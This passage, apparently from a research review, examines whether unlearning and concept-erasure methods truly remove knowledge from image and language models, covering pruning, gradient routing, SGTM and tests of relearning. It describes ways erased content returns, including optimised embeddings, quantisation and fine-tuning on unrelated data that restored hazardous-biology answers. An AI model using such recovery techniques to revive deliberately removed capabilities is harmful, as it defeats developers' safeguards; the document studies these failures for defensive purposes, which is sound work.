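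However, a value layer's activations depend only on the text embedding. Two different embeddings will almost always produce different activations there, even if the rest of the network stores the image only once. Suppose later layers produce a photograph whenever the outputs of two value neurons add up to 1. The caption gives outputs of 1 and 0, so switching off the first neuron blocks the photograph. An altered embedding that gives 0 and 1 brings it back through the second neuron, even though the network stores only one copy.

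Kowalczuk and colleagues themselves suggest something similar, that an input need not be exact as long as it steers the model towards the memorised internal state. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found duplication in the input too. The text encoder fills the unused places in a short prompt with padding, whose embeddings in effect duplicate the end-of-text embedding. For memorised captions, this padding had an unexpectedly large influence on the image.

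In layers that process the image directly, activations differed less between triggers for one image than between captions for different images, especially deeper in the network. This is consistent with the model storing one copy of the image that several triggers can reach. But several copies that produced the same picture would also make the later activations similar, so the result doesn't show whether the model stores one copy or several.

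A better test would look for later parts of the network whose removal blocks every trigger for one image without affecting other images. Finding such a part would make a single copy the likelier explanation. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons in convolutional layers, which process the image, but this did not stop the copying. The image may be spread over many of those neurons, or there may be more than one copy.

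### Training the whole model against the triggers

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require knowing where an image is stored. They repeatedly search for triggers and train all the model's weights so that it responds to them with similar pictures that are not copies. They mix in ordinary captioned images to protect the model's other abilities. For 112 images, this took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The standard quality measure improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6 (lower is better), but the fine-tuned model scored below the original on two measures of predicted human preference. A little more training on ordinary images closed most of that gap and left 3 per cent of the memorised images recoverable.

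They describe this as true removal, but their results don't fully support that. When they doubled the search to 100 steps and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29 per cent of the images. A search of that length recovered 8 per cent of non-memorised images from the original model, but it started from those images' captions, so the comparison is not exact. Training against longer searches reduced the 29 per cent to 5 per cent. The model may still hold traces of the images that take more effort to recover.

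Fine-tuning every weight succeeded, but this also doesn't show that the images were stored in every weight. More limited training, which added small adjustments to the existing layers, failed even after 50 passes. The researchers take this failure as further evidence that memorisation is spread through the model, but it could equally mean that the small adjustments were too weak to block so many routes to the images.

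*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes reducing a model's capacity so that it has less room to memorise, instead of looking for particular images. The method prunes the attention heads that contribute least when an image is nearly free of noise, then fine-tunes the rest.

### Erasing an object or a style

A concept such as Van Gogh's style is learned from many images, so there is no single original to compare an output with. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways of removing such a concept. In avoidance, the model learns to avoid the concept when a prompt names it, but could still generate it. In destruction, the model becomes much less likely to generate the concept, whatever the prompt.

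The experiments tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. UCE, RECE and ESD-x change only cross-attention weights. ESD-u uses the same approach as ESD-x but changes weights elsewhere in the noise predictor. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to make the concept more likely, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

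The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. For "finished image", the unedited model did the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. For "extra noise", the researchers added noise during generation and kept the best of several attempts.

| Method | Named in prompt (%) | Optimised embedding (%) | Finished image (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
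|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with an ordinary prompt. The three that change only cross-attention are the easiest to undo with an optimised embedding. Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u is especially useful here because they differ mainly in which weights they change. These results fit the evidence from memorised images, because an edit where the text enters the network can stop a prompt from producing a concept without removing the concept from the network.

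Optimised embeddings can also add information that a model never learned, so the second column may overstate how much of the concept survived. A half-finished image from the original model also contains information about the concept. Adding noise provides no such information, so the results of that test are better evidence that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u left the concept in the model. Lu and colleagues did not run the tests on a model trained without the concept.

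The methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so some of their resistance may come from a general loss of ability. Resistance also depended on the test. Recovery from STEREO rose from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent when the original model did the first 10 steps instead of 5.

It is also unclear how much else should be removed along with a concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods guided by example images can suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose. Methods guided only by text can miss related prompts that are worded differently.

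Newer methods try to change how the model draws a concept as well as how it responds to the concept's name. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit the concept out of example pictures and train the model towards the edited versions. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) argues that a method should also be judged by whether the concept stays suppressed when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

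## Removed knowledge that returns: pruned neurons and a network small enough to read

Further training can bring back a removed concept even when nobody is trying to recover it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reports an early test of this on three small language models.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

The researchers first trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 for three epochs (passes through the data) to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how far their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained each model on the same task.

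The table gives DistilBERT's F1 scores, which fall when a model misses names or marks the wrong words. A perfect score is 1.

| Stage | All names | Place names |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| Retrained for 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Retrained for 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 |

Pruning the neurons for people's names had much the same result. The score for those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020, then rose to 0.947 after two epochs.

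Lo and colleagues describe the recovery as rapid, but the intact model had needed only three epochs to learn the whole task. The retraining data was also full of labelled place names. The experiment therefore shows that the remaining half of the network could learn the concept, but not that it still held any of the concept after pruning.

DistilGPT2 provides weaker evidence. Pruning the place-name neurons lowered its overall score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The neurons the ranking tied to place names evidently mattered less to this model's task than randomly chosen ones. After eight epochs of retraining, the model that had lost its place-name neurons scored 0.507, higher than before pruning.

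Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept returned. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last two layers had 41 per cent of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, and after retraining they had 25 per cent (both figures allow for the pruned neurons). Layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. The paper reports a shift to earlier layers in DistilGPT2 too, but gives conflicting figures for the last layer's share before pruning, 26 and 7 per cent, so the direction of the shift is uncertain.

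Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to related words before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT at first responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" but also "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again. The neuron had become entangled, meaning that it represented both the old concept and the new one.

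Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but warn against drawing a definite link. Their results for people's names support this caution. After retraining, the last layer responded most strongly to these names, yet the average similarity between its neurons' old and new top words was only 0.04, where 1 means the same meaning.

Later experiments with larger models found slower recovery. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on pruned versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics and programming. Deleting the 35 per cent of MLP neurons least specific to mathematics cut the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 94.5 to 57.9 per cent, and two epochs of fine-tuning raised it to 73.8. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 84.0 to 22.4 per cent and recovered to 51.3. Deleting only the most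 task-specific neurons, about 10 per cent of the total, made performance collapse completely. The recovery figures are for models that had lost their least relevant neurons, so they don't show whether a skill returns after its most important neurons are gone.

### Reading a formula from the weights

In all these models, nobody can look at the weights and see whether a concept is still there. Kodama and colleagues used two-layer networks in which this is possible. Each network learned to decide whether a logical formula was true. A small formula of the same kind is

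(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

Each variable is 1 or 0, and each bracket is a clause. The formula is true if at least one clause has all its variables at 1. The formulas in the experiment had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables. Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as a concept.

A neuron can detect the first clause by computing x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replacing negative results with zero. It outputs 1 when both variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its incoming weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), so a researcher can read the clause from the positions of the large weights. A second neuron with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) detects the other clause, and the network returns "true" if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

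Trained networks are less tidy because one neuron may serve several clauses. A neuron with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) responds as strongly to x₁ and x₃ as to x₁ and x₂, although x₁ and x₃ together satisfy neither clause. Other neurons, with negative outgoing weights, cancel these false positives.

Kodama and colleagues erased one or two clauses from each network using one of three methods. Gradient ascent and the task vector method, which Lu and colleagues also tested on image generators, adjust the existing weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause. They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

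To see how much of the clause remained, they measured the cosine distance between its weights before and after the edit. The distance is 0 if the weights keep the same proportions and 1 if the two weight vectors are at right angles. They then trained each network for up to 60 epochs on one of three kinds of data, and counted the clause as recovered once the network answered "true" to 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied the clause.

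The table covers formulas whose clauses have no variables in common. The epochs are medians over the runs that recovered.

| Method | Cosine distance | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | All runs, 7 epochs | All runs, 9 epochs | 46% of runs, 37 epochs |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | All runs, 10 epochs | All runs, 10 epochs | 83% of runs, 14 epochs |
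| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | All runs, 17 epochs | No runs | No runs |

Gradient ascent left the pattern of the clause almost untouched. But cosine distance ignores the size of the weights, and size alone can determine whether a network detects a clause. Suppose an edit shrinks the first neuron's weights from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0). The cosine distance is still 0, but the neuron now outputs only 0.4 when both variables are 1, so the network returns "false". Raising the two weights to 0.76 brings the output to 0.52, and the network detects the clause again.

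The distilled network's own training did not include the target clause, so it serves as a control. Training on the same data restored the clause in every network edited by gradient ascent, but no distilled network learned it. This is good evidence that the edited networks still held something useful for relearning the clause. It doesn't show that a distilled network could never relearn the clause from the full data, because the recovery training used a learning rate fifty times lower than the distillation.

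Direct training brought the clause back in the distilled networks, but those 17 epochs may not reflect real learning. Kodama and colleagues describe the direct training data as inputs that satisfy the clause. A network can fit such data by answering "true" more readily to every input, and it would then pass the recovery test. The researchers also measured false alarms, but don't report them for the recovered networks.

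### Random drift or a reversed edit?

It is harder to explain why an erased clause returned after training on other clauses, because nothing in that training data satisfied the erased clause. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. The edit might have been so slight that almost any change to the weights undid it. Alternatively, training on the other clauses might have pushed the weights back towards their original values, because the clauses shared parts of the network.

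They compared the direction in which retraining moved a clause's weights with the direction that would exactly reverse the edit. In the example above, the reversal is (0.3, 0.3). A change of (0.06, 0.06) lies entirely along that line, so its parallel fraction is 1, while a change of (0.06, −0.06) is at right angles to it and has a fraction of 0. Random changes would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight.

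After training on other clauses, the fraction for the erased clause was between 0.98 and 1.00 with both gradient ascent and the task vector. Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift is a poor explanation and that recovery tends to restore the original encoding.

The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. The parallel fraction does not depend on the sign of the change, so a change of (−0.06, −0.06) also scores 1, even though it would push the clause further from recovery. All the variables in an AND clause also play the same role, so training may tend to raise or lower their weights together, whatever causes the change. Clauses that nobody had erased scored 0.96 to 0.99 in the same networks. A general rise in the weights could therefore produce the high fractions and lift a barely suppressed clause over the threshold, even if training had no tendency to restore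 that clause in particular.

Formulas with shared variables give better support for a specific link. When clauses shared variables, training on other clauses restored the erased clause in 83 per cent of the networks edited by gradient ascent, compared with 46 per cent when they shared none. The parallel fraction was 0.98 for erased clauses and 0.77 to 0.83 for the rest. This is what entanglement would predict, as in the three-weight network, where repairing the answer to question B also restored part of the answer to question A.

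Language models also regain removed knowledge when trained on unrelated data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a student project, training only on GSM8K mathematics problems raised an unlearned Llama 3 8B model's score on hazardous biology from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, close to the original 73.2. Multiple-choice scores like these can exaggerate recovery. In the same project's test of a different recovery method, only 40 to 47 per cent of the regained answers came with written reasoning that supported them.

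### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Some removed knowledge comes back without further training. Engineers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models from which they had tried to remove news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With removal methods that also protected the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the target knowledge before quantisation and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

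The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Matching" means training also kept the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's. "Retain training" means the model also trained on the retain set.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
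| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding didn't raise the score of the retrained model, which is the important control, so the text that reappeared in the unlearned models must have come from their weights. Gradient ascent alone seems to resist rounding only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retained material.

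Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the edits. Unlearning methods that protect other abilities use small learning rates and barely move the weights. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. If that is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 30 to 27. The edit survives at 8 bits, where the two values round to about 29.7 and 26.6, but at 4 bits both round to 25 and the edit is lost. Even a tiny edit can move a weight near a rounding boundary by a whole step at 4 bits, but most weights round to the same value as before the edit.

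An obvious remedy is to make larger edits. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, changed only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For NPO with matching, this cut the 4-bit recitation score from 70.9 to 16.1. But the same model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, no lower than the original model's 36.8 at 4 bits, so the larger edits had apparently removed the novels' wording but not the facts about them. With gradient ascent and retain training, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent.

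### Concept vectors left in place

Some parts of larger networks can be read. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for individual value vectors with a clear meaning. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores show which words the vector makes more likely. For one vector, the top tokens included "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

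LLaMA-2-7B and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 value vectors. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to find vectors with a clear theme and then checked the best candidates by hand. They added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts did not. This left 285 "concept vectors" across the two models, all in the middle and upper layers.

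They then unlearned the concepts and inspected the vectors. After methods such as gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.999. In LLaMA, the overlap between the old and new vectors' top 200 tokens was at least 0.98, where 1 means identical lists. The models had largely stopped giving their original answers about the concepts, so the methods seem to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. In a smaller test on ten concepts, the average activation of the concept vectors fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after one method and 1.42 after another, which suggests the models were using the intact vectors less.

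Hong and colleagues inspected only vectors that they could recognise. They acknowledge that unlearning may have changed other weights that hold the same knowledge, including some in the attention layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also spreads small changes over a whole model, so almost any single vector would probably look much the same afterwards.

For comparison, they destroyed only the concept vector. The table shows how similar each LLaMA model's answers were to its original ones, where 1 means identical.

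| Change to the model | Questions about the concept | Questions about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector destroyed | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| MEMIT, a multi-layer relative of ROME | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Destroying a random vector barely changed the answers, so the concept vector clearly mattered. But even after it was destroyed, answers about the concept kept much of their similarity to the original answers. Hong and colleagues think other weights probably hold the rest of the knowledge. Some of the similarity may also come from shared wording, since a wrong answer can repeat most of a right one. MEMIT, which changed four layers, was far better at disrupting answers about the concept, but it did much more damage elsewhere.

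### Telling the causes of return apart

Removed knowledge can return for at least three reasons. The edit may destroy one copy and miss others, or it may leave the knowledge in place and only stop it from reaching the output. In both of these cases, the removal failed. The third possibility is that the edit did remove the knowledge, and the network then learned it again from new data, with help from related features that survived.

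Relearning speed alone can't separate these causes, but a test can rule out fresh learning by withholding the information. The tests with rounding and mathematics problems do this, since rounding uses no data and the problems contain no virology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more direct test. They made a model unlearn facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of these facts and tested it on the rest.

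On knowledge from pretraining, Llama 3 8B regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The retraining could not have taught the answers, so they were still in the weights. But the test doesn't show whether the removal missed a copy of them or only blocked the model from outputting them.

To separate those two causes, an experimenter could destroy the edited weights and repeat the recovery test. If the knowledge still returned, other weights must hold it. If it no longer returned, the edited weights were probably the only ones that held it, and the edit had merely suppressed it.

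| Test | A missed copy | A suppressing edit | Fresh learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the weights without training | No return expected | Returns if the edit was small | Cannot return |
| Train on independent facts, test on the rest | Can return | Can return | Cannot return |
| Give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge | It learns more slowly | It learns more slowly | It learns about as fast |
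| Destroy the edited weights, then train on independent facts | Can return | Returns only if the knowledge was stored elsewhere | Cannot return |

By these standards, Lo and colleagues' results could reflect either copies that pruning missed or new learning during retraining. Retraining on text without place names and then testing on place names would have distinguished the two. Zhang and colleagues' results are the clearest case of suppression, because rounding mainly cancels small edits. Kodama and colleagues' networks also point to suppression, since the clause's pattern was still visible in the weights that had encoded it. Destroying a concept vector gives the best evidence that copies exist elsewhere, but it is an imperfect measure of how much they hold.

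Deeb and Roger also ran a test in which they knew roughly where the knowledge was. They taught Llama 3 8B the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 98 to 35 per cent. After retraining on some of those people, accuracy on the other forgotten people rose to 83 per cent. The knowledge came back after an edit in the wrong place had suppressed it, which partly answers a question left open by Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted facts.

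When Deeb and Roger let the same unlearning method change every layer, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy on birth years, not much better than guessing among four answers. The contrast suggests that access to the weights that store a fact matters for erasing it, as did the leakage from LACUNA's planted models. But the two runs also used different retain sets and settings, and RMU failed to erase the same birth years even when Deeb and Roger didn't confine it to the wrong half of the network.

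## Confining a subject to chosen weights during pretraining

In Deeb and Roger's experiment, facts came back after unlearning had changed the wrong half of the network. A developer can avoid searching for the right weights by choosing before pretraining which weights will hold a subject, then deleting those weights afterwards. Maini and colleagues did this for memorised labels in image classifiers, and Boglioni and colleagues used similar restrictions to plant personal details. For a whole subject, such as biology, the approach works only if the rest of the network doesn't learn it too.

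### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to choose which parts of a network learn from each training example. The whole network still helps to predict every token, but before each weight update, a mask multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the example. Text about viruses, for instance, might update only the weights of a few chosen neurons, while other text updates every weight.

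In one test, a language model was trained so that the token "California" could affect learning through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was most closely aligned with "California", but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" ranked soon after it. This restriction had not applied to those words, so related knowledge ended up in the same dimension without being confined to it.

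To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. They routed words from stories about trees and forests to the added neurons, deleted those neurons, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the subject than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but it made the model worse at predicting other stories. When they labelled all of the forest stories, leaving them out worked best, and routing was no harder to reverse than RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal states, after allowing for general damage.

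They also routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons clearly affected much more than virology. The loss showed the intended larger increase on virology text only after the researchers had retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two virology passages. It was then 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

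### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted subject. The reserved weights include each neuron's incoming weights and its value vector. All the others are general weights. Training treats three groups of text differently:

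| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| A sample labelled as other subjects | General only | General only |
| Everything else | All | All |

Switching off the reserved weights for the sample trains the general weights to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

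Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which also changes the signal that reaches earlier layers. With their masks, forget examples could still update the outgoing weights of general neurons. SGTM computes the whole gradient as usual, then discards the part that would change the general weights.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the tokens as biology. They turned the reserved weights off for a random tenth of the remaining text.

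Two models trained on filtered data served as comparisons. The weak filter removed the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both models trained for as many steps as the SGTM model, so they saw more of the remaining text than it did.

The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 20 per cent means ordinary training on all the text would have needed 20 per cent less computation to reach the same loss. A high penalty is good on biology, the subject to be removed, and bad on general knowledge. A negative penalty means the model did better than with ordinary training.

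| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 to 6 |

The paper gives the general penalty of SGTM as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another. But a developer who wants to remove biology would be choosing between SGTM and filtering. SGTM's disadvantage on general knowledge is about 14 per cent compared with the weak filter, because the filtered model was trained on other subjects in the time saved.

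SGTM removed more biology than either filter for the same reduction in other knowledge. Throughout training, it had a higher loss on biology than either filter when they were compared at equal general performance or at equal performance on related subjects. Medical articles contain some biology, which the weak filter leaves in and the strict filter removes along with the rest of medicine. SGTM performed between the two filters on related subjects and removed more biology than either.

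Deleting neurons can also raise the loss misleadingly, by making a few biology words extremely improbable. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting one number for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. The remaining increase was spread over many biology tokens.

However, the model had learned little biology even before the deletion, when its compute penalty on biology was already 85 per cent. The masks had prevented most of the learning, and deletion removed much of what was left. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology text update the token embeddings and all the value vectors. Its biology penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent afterwards. This version would suit a developer who wanted to offer the full model to trusted users, but more biology remained after deletion. Boglioni and colleagues had a similar problem when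 they confined personal details to very few weights and the models memorised too few of the details.

### How long biology took to return

Shilov and colleagues next trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did. They also tested a copy of the ordinary model after trying to remove its knowledge of biology with RMU.

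| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

The filtered models are useful controls because they had never trained on the biology articles. The SGTM model took about as long as they did to recover biology, so it seems to have retained little that helped with relearning. Gradient descent can't revive a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, so the reserved neurons could not take part in the recovery and the model had to relearn biology in its general weights.

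General damage could also have slowed the SGTM model's recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first. They take this as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

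The comparison with RMU is less fair because RMU had to remove biology from a model that had fully learned it, while the SGTM model had never learned much of it. Testing the looser version of SGTM would have given a better comparison, but the researchers report relearning only for the strict version.

### Absorption

A classifier will miss some of the text that a developer wants to confine. With gradient routing, much of what the network learns from this unlabelled text also seems to end up in the reserved weights, although no mask confines it to them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved weights, which then help to predict related unlabelled text and so leave less error for the general weights to correct.

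A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose the strength of its answer to a biology question is r + g, where r is a reserved weight and g is a general one. Both start at zero, and the strength should equal 1. A fifth of the biology examples are not labelled as biology. Every example raises r, but only the unlabelled ones raise g, so r grows five times as fast. Learning stops when the sum reaches 1, with r at about 0.83 and g at about 0.17. Deleting r then leaves about 17 per cent of the answer's strength. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, training on the unlabelled fifth would eventually have raised g to 1.

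Absorption is much stronger if the answer passes through two layers, because each weight's gradient is then multiplied by the other weight on its path. The reserved path grows faster, which makes its gradients larger still. If all four weights start at 0.01, the general path ends up contributing only about 0.06 per cent of the answer. Real networks are unlikely to do this well, because their general weights have already grown by learning other subjects and can be used for biology too.

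Absorption can happen only if the reserved weights help predict the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design with separate MLP layers for each kind of text. Unlabelled forest stories never passed through the forest layers, so the general layers had to learn them, and no absorption occurred.

SGTM has the same weakness when biology appears in the sample for which the reserved weights are off. When Shilov and colleagues deliberately introduced labelling errors, they always put the missed examples in the unlabelled group. Their tests therefore show what happens when a classifier is unsure, but not when it confidently gives the wrong label.

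### Measuring the leakage

To measure how much escapes absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and calculated

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

The equivalent tokens are the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss. In one run, a model with 64 million parameters saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish. After the deletion, it had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled tokens. With filtering, the leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the general weights learn from every token that the filter misses.

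Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without masks, and measured the size of the gradient relative to that of the weights. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But this model had already learned to keep Spanish there, so the test doesn't show how the separation develops when labels are missing. The general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

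### Did larger models have less leakage because of spare capacity?

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled.

SGTM stops labelled Spanish text from changing the general weights at all, so those weights can learn Spanish only from the text that the labels miss. A larger network therefore does not necessarily store more of a second copy, even though it has more general weights in which to do so. In Maini and colleagues' image classifiers, more room did seem to lead to more copying, as more wrong labels survived removal when more of the neurons were always active. But those always-active neurons trained on every wrong label.

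The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a network is under no pressure to duplicate knowledge it can already get from the reserved weights, unless those weights are too few to hold it. This is a good reason to think that spare capacity need not lead to duplicates, but "no pressure" is too strong, because in the two-weight example the general weight learns part of the answer before the reserved weight has finished learning it. One commenter on the post expected that gradients passing back through the reserved weights would make earlier layers learn the same material. SGTM prevents this for labelled text, but unlabelled text can still change every layer.

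The trend is also weak evidence about spare capacity, because several things changed with model size. Every model had 64 reserved neurons and one reserved head per block, so the reserved share of each MLP layer fell from 12.5 to 3.1 per cent. But the number of reserved weights rose about elevenfold, based on the published dimensions, partly because the largest model had twice as many blocks and four times as many weights per neuron as the smallest. The largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps, which may have given the reserved weights more time to specialise.

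English and Spanish are also unusually easy to separate, since they share few words. A better test of spare capacity would change only the number of general neurons, keeping the reserved weights and training text the same. It would also include relearning, because the leakage measure is based on outputs and could miss suppressed knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and their largest model was tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later used added modules in a larger model, with hundreds of millions of parameters, and left half the data unlabelled (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). With the modules removed, the model did as well on the unwanted subjects as a model trained ordinarily with 60 per cent of the computation. The figure for filtering was 85 per cent, so filtering removed less of the ability. Roland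 and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but did not test that directly.

### Models with different amounts of entanglement

Some knowledge is hard to separate, whichever part of a network a developer assigns it to. The forum post *Gradient Routing* describes such cases as "an uphill battle". In one experiment, a small network was trained to encode handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. The split worked only with a heavy penalty on the size of the code. Without routing, a network trained on only some of the digits could also reconstruct the others, so the digits evidently share many features.

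Researchers had long suspected that this kind of sharing makes unlearning more damaging. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. One model was trained normally throughout, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training steps. The researchers kept the reserved weights this time because they wanted models that all contained biology but differed in how entangled it was with other subjects.

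To check that they had succeeded, they passed articles on biology and on unrelated subjects through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each article. By all three measures of distance they used, the two groups moved further apart as the share of SGTM training rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. Articles on unrelated subjects and articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine, also moved apart from each other, but only a quarter to a third as much.

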